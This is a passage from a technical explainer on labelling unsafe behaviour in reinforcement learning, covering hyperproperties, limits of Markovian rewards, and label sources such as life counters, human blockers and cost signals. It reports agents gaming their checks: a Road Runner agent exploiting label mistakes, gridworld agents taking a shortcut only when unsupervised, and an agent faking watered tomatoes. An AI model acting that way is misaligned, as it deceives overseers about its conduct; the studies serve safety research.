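Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Recharge at least once every 1,000 steps" has definite violations, and counting the steps since the last recharge is enough to label them. The diver rule in Seaquest is another example, with a limit of 30 steps. But the deadline changes the requirement, since a robot that recharges after 1,001 steps violates the 1,000-step rule but not the version without a deadline.

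The end of a run acts as a deadline. A boxer who has not landed a punch by the end of the match has failed to land one. The missing-gain rules for Bowling likewise relied on the end of an attempt.

### Requirements on many runs

Suppose a safety requirement allows an agent to fail in at most 1% of its runs. One agent fails in 1 run out of 200 and another in 1 out of 20. Only the first meets the requirement, but both can produce the same failed run and the same successful run, step for step. No function of a single run can therefore distinguish the two agents, even if it uses every state and action.

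Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named requirements of this type hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's runs is one of those sets.

One example is a computer service with a one-second limit on mean response time. If the limit applies to each run separately, any run with a mean above one second violates it. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, such a run may be acceptable, depending on how fast the others are.

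The set of possible runs is not enough to determine a failure rate, because the two agents above can produce exactly the same runs and differ only in how often each run occurs. Clarkson and Schneider deal with this by including the transition probabilities in the states.

A finite batch of recordings also cannot settle with certainty whether the mean response time is below one second. However slow the recorded responses are, further runs with many quick responses could bring the mean below that limit. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty with this feature hyperliveness, and they put a requirement to succeed with high probability in the same class. A limit on the longest response time in each run would be an ordinary safety property, but it would be a different requirement.

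A tester can check statistically, though not with certainty, whether an agent's failure rate is below a limit such as 1%. If an agent fails in 10 of 100 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be 1%, but an agent with that rate would fail 10 or more times in fewer than one in ten million such tests. Showing that an agent meets the limit takes more runs. Even with no failures, a tester needs 299 runs for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Score-based labels can supply the number of failed runs for these tests, but they cannot mark any one of those runs as the violation.

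For other hyperproperties, several runs together can prove a violation. For example, a hospital might require that a patient's name never affect the dose that a deterministic program recommends. If changing only the name changes the dose, the two runs together prove a violation, though neither does alone.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if k runs are always enough to prove a violation. They show that such a requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a larger system that runs k copies of the original side by side. A labelling function for the dose requirement could therefore take a pair of histories as input. *HypRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find policies for hyperproperties.

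### Safety thresholds and the scalarisation theorem

Designers often want an agent to get as much reward as it can while staying within a safety limit. The delivery robot described earlier can take a safe route for a reward of 1 or a risky route for a reward of 10. The risky route has a 10% chance of a crash, which replaces the reward with a penalty of C. If the owner accepts a crash in at most 5% of deliveries, the best policy is to choose the risky route at random half the time. The robot then crashes in 5% of deliveries and gets an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5, before any penalty.

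No penalty leads the robot to this policy. If it takes the risky route with probability q, its expected return is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (9 − 0.1C) = 1 + q(8 − 0.1C)

The robot maximizes its expected return by always taking the risky route when C is below 80 and never taking it when C is above 80. At exactly 80, every value of q gives the same expected return. The owner ranks policies higher as q rises to 0.5 and much lower beyond that, but the expected return is linear in q.

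Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. Let R₁, …, Rₖ be several such rewards, and let Jᵢ(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π under Rᵢ. Consider any rule that ranks all policies using only the numbers J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π). If a single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum

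w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

with fixed weights. The proof has three main steps:

1. For each state and action, compute how often a policy is expected to use that pair, counting later uses less because of the discount. Every expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights.
2. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns too.
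3. The return under the single reward is therefore a linear function that depends on the policy only through J₁, …, Jₖ, which are themselves linear. Such a function must be a weighted sum of them, possibly with a constant added.

The third step also requires that the achievable numbers fill enough space in every direction, which Skalse and Abate take from their earlier work. They compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who gave conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

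A single reward can therefore express a rule only if some weighted sum ranks policies the same way. The table below lists four rules that do not meet this condition and the special cases in which one reward is enough.

| Rule for ranking policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Reach a threshold on the first return, then maximise the second | No policy can reach the threshold, every policy reaches it, or both rewards rank policies alike |
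| Maximise the first return and use the others only to break ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them alike or in exactly opposite orders |
| Maximise the lowest of the returns | The same return is the lowest for every policy |
| Reach as many thresholds as possible | No threshold separates one policy from another |

The first rule describes an agent with a safety limit, and the second describes one that always puts safety first. A separate cost signal avoids the scalarisation problem, but a recording of one run still cannot show whether the agent stays within the limit, because the limit applies to an average over runs.

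### Aversion to risk

An agent that maximises its average return may accept gambles that a cautious person would refuse. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed reward of 5 with a gamble that has a 50% chance of paying 11 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so the agent takes it.

Economists often model caution by applying a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, to the amount gained. With the square root, the certain reward is worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √11, or about 1.66, so the agent would refuse the gamble. A designer might hope to change the individual rewards so that the new return is the square root of the old one.

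Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward cannot express risk aversion about the return of another Markovian reward when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and this change never alters the choice between gambles. The theorem rules out exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utility, the three most common models of risk aversion.

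Environments where only one path leads to each state are exceptions, because the state then reveals everything that came before. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would not work in another environment.

The underlying problem is that a cautious choice can depend on what the agent has already gained. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. An agent that always chooses 1 gets a total of 1 or 2, so its policy scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always gets a total of 1, so its policy scores 1. The second policy scores higher, but the agent has to remember the first reward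 to follow it.

### Requirements on what the agent could have done

A modal task depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Skalse and Abate's main example is "You should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can satisfy without ever going back.

Suppose a robot can enter either of two storerooms. One door opens from both sides, and the other locks behind the robot. In either room, the robot stays where it is and receives a reward of 0 at every step. The two runs have identical rewards, but the robot can leave only the first room. A label based on the score must be the same for both runs, so by the recoverability criterion it is wrong for one of them.

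Someone who knows how the doors work can label the rooms easily. A program works backward from the start state through the possible transitions and marks every state that has a path back to the start. The remaining states are unsafe. The requirement then becomes an ordinary invariant that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

Dead ends are also modal, since they depend on what would happen under every possible choice. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal requirements could make agents more robust. An agent trained in a simulator might do better to avoid states close to danger as well as unsafe ones, because the simulator may underestimate the risk.

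An agent can produce the same full record of states and actions in two buildings that have the same layout but different locks. Skalse and Abate therefore define a modal reward R(s, a, τ) that depends on the transition function τ as well as on the state and action. In any one known environment, τ is fixed, so the modal reward is an ordinary reward. But no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment unless τ makes no difference to the ranking.

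They also outline how an agent could learn such a task without knowing the transitions. The agent learns a second set of values, using a reward of 1 for entering the start state and a discount factor close to 1. These values are zero in any state from which the agent cannot return to the start. The agent then multiplies its task reward by a function of this second value, so it earns nothing in those states. The second set of values must describe the optimal policy rather than the agent's current one, so the agent has to learn it with a method such as Q-learning.

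Skalse and Abate did not test this method, and it depends on where the task reward's zero point is set. If the robot loses a point for every step, being in a room with no exit would cancel the loss, giving the robot a reason to lock itself in.

### Making a chosen policy optimal

The negative results on thresholds and modal tasks concern whether a reward can rank all policies correctly. Making one policy optimal is a weaker requirement, and a reward can meet it for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In a construction that Skalse and Abate describe, the designer assigns a reward of 0 to the prescribed action and −1 to every other action, which makes the prescribed policy the only optimal one.

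Skalse and Abate defend the stronger demand by noting that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. Under the simple construction, a robot that departs from its instructions once, by driving off a bridge, can have a higher return than one that makes two harmless detours. Labels based on the sign of the reward would be no better, because they would mark departures from the instructions rather than danger. The designer also has to know the right action in every state before training starts.

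The construction also doesn't cover policies that must choose actions at random. No Markovian reward makes the half-and-half delivery policy the only optimal one, and the same is true of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

A designer can also make a demand of intermediate strength by listing several acceptable policies and requiring that all of them, and no others, be optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some lists have no suitable reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which allows four policies. If all four are optimal, every direction is a best choice in every square, so a policy that keeps turning is optimal too.

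Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a known environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More lists had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies had to beat the others but did not have to tie with each other. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure about the environment may have no correct reward to choose.

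### Adding memory

The grid task becomes easy if the state includes the direction of the agent's first move. The designer can then penalise any move in another direction.

Bowling and colleagues show how far this remedy extends. They start from a person's preferences between histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory, there is a utility u(h) for each history h, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The reward for a step t after history h can then be

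u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. A designer can therefore use the square root of the total points as the utility. If the agent first gains 4 points and then 5, the new rewards are √4 = 2 and √9 − √4 = 1, which add up to √9 = 3. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom only when the reward must depend on the latest step alone.

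A complete history may be too long for an agent or its designer to store. A bigger problem, which more memory cannot fix, is that safety thresholds violate two of the four axioms, independence and continuity. Independence requires that a person who prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. With the 5% limit on crashes, the owner of the delivery robot prefers the safe route to the risky one, on which the robot crashes 10% of the time. Now suppose that a coin toss sends the robot along the safe route on tails and along the owner's choice on heads. Choosing the risky route now leads to a crash in only 5% of deliveries, which is within the limit, and earns 5 on average instead of 1, so the owner prefers it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a threshold violates continuity.

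Memory also solves only part of the variance problem. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the first reward to the state overcomes the difficulty in their example. This does allow a reward under which the right policy is optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the designer's full ranking. With the same penalty of three times the variance, a certain total of 0 is worth 0 and a certain total of 2 is worth 2, but a coin toss between them is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than either certain total. Under any reward, the average return of the coin toss would lie between the two certain returns.

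A longer memory does not give a label the information it lacks about liveness and modal requirements, because the memory still contains only the past and only the moves that the agent actually made.

### Using several rewards

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) keeps several rewards separate and sets a lower bound on the expected return of each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every bound.

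Suppose an agent alternates between two states and must choose action a in one and action b in the other, in either order. One Markovian reward is not enough, for the same reason as in the grid task. Miura's solution uses two rewards. Action a gives 0 on both, while action b gives 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The bounds are 2 for the first reward and −8 for the second, with a discount factor of 0.9.

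| Policy | First return | Second return | Meets both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | 0 | 0 | no |
| a in the first state, b in the second | 4.7 | −4.7 | yes |
| b in the first state, a in the second | 5.3 | −5.3 | yes |
| b in both states | 10 | −10 | no |

Miura proves that suitable rewards and bounds exist for any division of deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one group takes each action in each state exactly as often as a policy in the other. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. The deterministic policies lie at the corners of a solid shape. Each reward and its bound make a flat cut through this shape, and one cut is enough to remove one corner.

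The number of rewards needed is therefore at most the number of unacceptable policies, and it is often much smaller because one cut can remove several corners. The upper limit can still be very large, since an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ (more than a million) deterministic policies. Someone also has to decide in advance which policies are acceptable.

The bounds sort policies into two groups but do not rank them, and Miura leaves rankings to later work. Bounds on expected returns also cannot accept a set of good policies while rejecting a mixture of them. For example, an agent that chooses between a and b at random at every step has expected returns of 5 and −5, so it meets both bounds, although it chooses the same action twice in a row half the time.

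## Labels made from lives, pixels, people and separate cost signals

When the score does not identify an unsafe event, researchers need another source of labels. The main ones are the life counter, the screen image, a human overseer, and a signal that a developer adds to the environment for this purpose. These sources differ in which events they can detect, how much work they take, and how they fail.

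### The life counter

A label based on lives takes a single comparison. Giacobbe and colleagues mark a state as unsafe if the counter is lower than it was in the previous state:

unsafe at step t if livesₜ < livesₜ₋₁

This rule catches the deaths in *Pitfall!* that cost no points, and reward clipping does not affect it. It can miss a death if the player also gains a bonus life in the same step, but this should be rare.

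The rule cannot distinguish between causes of death, such as overheating and a missile hit in Assault, and it misses any harm that doesn't lead to a lost life, such as a car hitting the chicken in Freeway. If a game continues until the last life is gone, good and bad agents both lose all their lives, so deaths per frame are a better measure than deaths per game.

### Pixels and object positions

The screen often shows information that the life counter doesn't, such as the temperature of the cannon in Assault. Atari graphics are simple enough for a program to read while the game runs, but Giacobbe and colleagues found that pixel labels took "by far the most work" and were the most prone to mistakes. They do not report how often the labels were wrong.

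Each game needs its own rules, and small details of the graphics can break them. For example, some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame, so a rule that checks a single frame may miss a missile that is about to hit the player.

*OCAtari* (2023) presents software that removes part of this work. It adds a list of the objects on the screen to ALE's games, either by finding them in the picture with simple computer vision or by reading the console's memory and converting it into the same kind of list. The second method already includes much of the interpretation that had led Giacobbe and colleagues to give up on memory.

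With such a list, a program can label collisions by testing whether two rectangles overlap. The label can still be wrong, because the rectangles around a car and a chicken may overlap before the game registers a hit. The vision method also builds a new list for every frame, so a program that checks whether a particular missile has disappeared must match objects between frames itself. A person still has to decide which arrangements of objects are unsafe and test the rule.

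### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch agents learn three Atari games and block any action about to cause a "catastrophe". They defined one catastrophe for each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
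| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

The game ran slowly while the human overseer watched. If an action looked catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. This labeled every state-action pair "blocked" or "not blocked". After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for the rest of training at normal speed. The researchers set its threshold low to avoid misses, accepting some false alarms.

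The Blocker's labels apply before the harm occurs, whereas a life counter changes only after a death. These early labels are useful only if the last few actions before a catastrophe can still prevent it. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that could be prevented this late, so the overseer did not have to be good at the game. These catastrophes are much like the shallow properties in the later Atari study.

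They estimate the overseer's time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker, which comes to about 4.4 hours of labeling. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Labels of this kind take longer to collect as the agent becomes safer, so it is best to collect them early. For Montezuma's Revenge, where some dangerous ledges are in rooms that agents take a very long time to reach, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of human work.

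In Road Runner, an agent exploited mistakes in the labels. By dying at the right moment on Level 1, an agent can repeat part of the level and earn more points than it would on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not stop it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An error rate measured on old recordings would not have predicted this failure, because the agent found the corner only after long training against the Blocker.

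For comparison, the researchers heavily penalized other agents for each catastrophe but did not block them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained agent still attempted one in Pong. The rate was 0.012 per episode while the agent kept learning, and zero when they switched off learning and had the agent always take its preferred action. Agents that rarely experienced the penalty apparently forgot it, which is a good reason to keep a blocking label in place after training.

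### Finding the point of no return with a few questions

An overseer can label some runs without watching every step. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues study robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot return from it to its starting conditions without help. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once per run.

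A program can find this point by binary search. It asks a person whether the state in the middle of the run is reversible. If it is, the program labels the first half as reversible and searches the second half. Otherwise, it labels the second half as irreversible and searches the first. A run of 10,000 steps needs about 14 questions instead of 10,000. On difficult object-handling tasks, Xie and colleagues' robots needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

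Because the program asks fewer questions, each answer matters more. Suppose the object falls at step 2,000 and the person wrongly calls step 5,000 reversible. The program then labels the 3,000 states in between as reversible and never asks about them again. The method also works only for permanent conditions, such as dead ends. It would not work for goals conceded in Ice Hockey, since a match can have many, with safe play in between.

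### One verdict for a whole run

People may find it easier to judge a complete run than each of its steps. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator labels a run, or a segment of one, unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The program then has to infer which steps were unsafe.

Multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe gives the probability that the run is safe, but over many steps this product is close to zero even if every step looks safe. With a probability of 0.99 per step, a run of 500 steps gets 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. When Chirra and colleagues trained a network this way, the training signals either vanished or became extremely large.

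They therefore give every step the verdict of its run and train a network on these labels, although many of them are wrong. If g is how often a state and action occur in safe runs and b is how often they occur in unsafe runs, the ideal network's estimate is

probability of being safe = g / (g + b)

The step gets the label "unsafe" if the network's estimated probability that it came from a safe run is below one half. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe run, so an ideal network gives it an estimate of zero, and the only errors are safe steps labeled unsafe.

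Suppose 60 of 100 runs are unsafe. The starting state occurs once in every run, so its estimate is 0.4 and it gets the label "unsafe", even if nothing dangerous can happen there. A harmless corridor that the agent enters in 20 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones has an estimate of 0.67 and gets the right label. The method therefore works badly when most runs fail, as they often do early in training. Chirra and colleagues had this problem in a driving simulator. Nearly every long segment from an untrained agent would have been unsafe, so they used a verdict for each step instead.

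Because the errors are false alarms, a policy that stays within a cost limit under the ideal labels also stays within it under the correct ones. The policy may be too cautious, though, and the caution can be hard to unlearn because an agent that avoids a wrongly labelled area does not produce the safe runs that would correct the label.

The table below compares agents trained with the true costs to agents trained with labels learned from one verdict per run. Each cell gives the return, then the share of steps that violated the safety rule.

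| Environment | True costs (best run) | Learned labels (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 / 0.84% | 9.4 / 0.54% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 / 0.42% | 2,113 / 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 / 0.16% | 2,783 / 0.05% |

The agents with learned labels were about as safe in most cases but got lower returns, which fits the prediction that the labels make them too cautious. Comparing an average with the best of several runs somewhat exaggerates the gap in returns.

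To save work, the method collects verdicts only on runs with enough states that earlier feedback didn't cover. Point Circle needed about 890 verdicts. In Point Goal, a robot touches small obstacles so briefly that the researchers again used a verdict for each step, or 7.9 million verdicts over about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured, a person would need 73 days without a break to give that many.

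A script produced all of these verdicts from the true costs, so the results do not include the effect of human mistakes. A person who overlooked a single collision would label every step of the run "safe".

### Cost signals from the developer

A developer who controls the simulator can report unsafe events directly, as OpenAI did with the cost signal in Safety Gym. Chirra and colleagues describe the cost rules in Safety Gymnasium, a later set of environments. In one task, each collision adds a cost of 1. In another, the robot incurs a cost when it crosses either of two boundary lines. Simulated walking robots incur a cost when they move faster than half the top speed that an agent reached when trained without the limit.

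The simulator has exact positions and speeds, so these labels match their rules perfectly, but the rules may not describe danger. Half of top speed is a convenient limit for a benchmark, but its definition doesn't depend on when a robot would fall or hurt someone.

Biased Pendulum, another environment in their experiments, shows why the separate signal is necessary. A cart that balances a pole earns the full reward of 1 per step at any position x ≤ −0.01, and incurs a cost at x ≤ −0.015. A cart at −0.012 and one at −0.02 earn the same reward, but only the second incurs a cost, so no score-based label can separate them under the recoverability criterion.

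In Blocked Swimmer, a simulated swimmer earns more reward the further right it moves but must not pass x = 0.5, so it can earn more by breaking the rule. One baseline that Chirra and colleagues tested earned an average return of 87 and broke the rule in 93% of steps. The best agent trained with the true costs earned 23 and broke it in 4%.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate labels for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One label records whether the robot completed its task, and another records at each step whether it touched an obstacle. A trial counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without touching an obstacle.

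In tests on real robots, WoVR, a method with no safety constraint, completed 66% of its trials but only 22% safely, so two-thirds of its successes involved a collision. SafeVLA, which limits a safety cost, completed 40% of its trials and 36% safely, so it ranks below WoVR on completion but above it on safe completion. *SafeDojo*'s own method completed 76% of its trials and 70% safely. The samples are small, at 50 trials per method.

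The contact label is not enough on its own either. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate and a pudding next to it. A method that filters out dangerous movements avoided every collision but never completed the task.

*SafeDojo* trains a network to predict contact from labelled simulations, half of them with collisions, so the training data required no real collisions. Training on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks gave an area under the ROC curve between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But a yes-or-no contact label does not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow, and it marks a near miss as safe.

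### A performance measure hidden from the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid environments with two scores. The agent receives the ordinary reward but never sees the performance score, which reflects what the researchers really want. They trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. In the following four environments, both earned high rewards but had poor performance scores.

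| Environment | What the reward encourages | What the hidden measure adds or counts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reaching a goal quickly | A penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing a box where the agent cannot move it back |
| Absent supervisor | Avoiding a shortcut only when a supervisor is present | The penalty of 30 for the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor is present |
| Boat race | Entering arrow tiles in the right direction | Progress around the track |
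| Tomato watering | Seeing watered tomatoes | Tomatoes that really are watered |

In the absent-supervisor environment, the same shortcut brings a large penalty when the supervisor is present and none when the supervisor is absent. A single-loss rule with a suitable threshold would therefore catch the shortcut only when the supervisor is present, which is when a trained agent avoids it.

The tomato environment also shows a weakness of labels based on pixels. The agent can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. A labelling function that uses the agent's view would count dry tomatoes as watered, just as the reward does. The hidden measure avoids this error by using the true state of the environment, which the researchers can access because they wrote the program.

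The measure is limited as a safety label because it combines safety with task success, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. It also has to be written separately for each environment.

An agent that is given a safety signal may not use it. In a fifth environment, a robot had to cross an island without touching the water, and its observations included the distance to the nearest water. Both agents eventually solved the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither training method could use the signal as a constraint.

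### Harmful acts in text games

Life counters and collision detectors cannot detect theft or betrayal. Text games are convenient for labelling such acts because the text describes them, and many adventure games award points for stealing or killing.

For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues annotated every possible game state in 25 text adventures to measure immoral behaviour separately from the score. They also used a language model with some knowledge of everyday morality to steer agents during play. This reduced immoral behaviour without lowering the agents' scores.

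The *MACHIAVELLI* benchmark (2023), by Pan and colleagues, is much larger, with 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and more than half a million scenes. Language models produced the labels, which cover power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations such as deception. The researchers found the models more accurate than human annotators. But people disagree more about what counts as an ethical violation than about whether a robot touched a box, so accuracy here partly means agreement with a particular set of human judgements. Pan and colleagues also found some conflict between earning a high reward and behaving ethically, though steering again reduced the harm.

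### Which source can label which property

The table compares the sources on four properties. The last is the requirement that an agent always be able to return to its starting state.

| Source | Knockout in Boxing | Loss of a life | Overheating in Assault | No way back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | yes | depends on the game | no | no |
| Life counter | no | yes | no, since other deaths look the same | no |
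| Pixels or object positions | yes, from the displayed points | yes, if the lives are on screen | yes, from the temperature bar | only with a map of possible moves |
| Person judging each step | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the person knows which moves are possible |
| Person judging whole runs | yes for the run, roughly for the step | yes for the run, roughly for the step | yes for the run, roughly for the step | only if the person knows which moves are possible |
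| Developer's separate signal | yes, if the developer includes it | yes, if the developer includes it | yes, if the developer includes it | yes, if the developer computes it from the possible moves |
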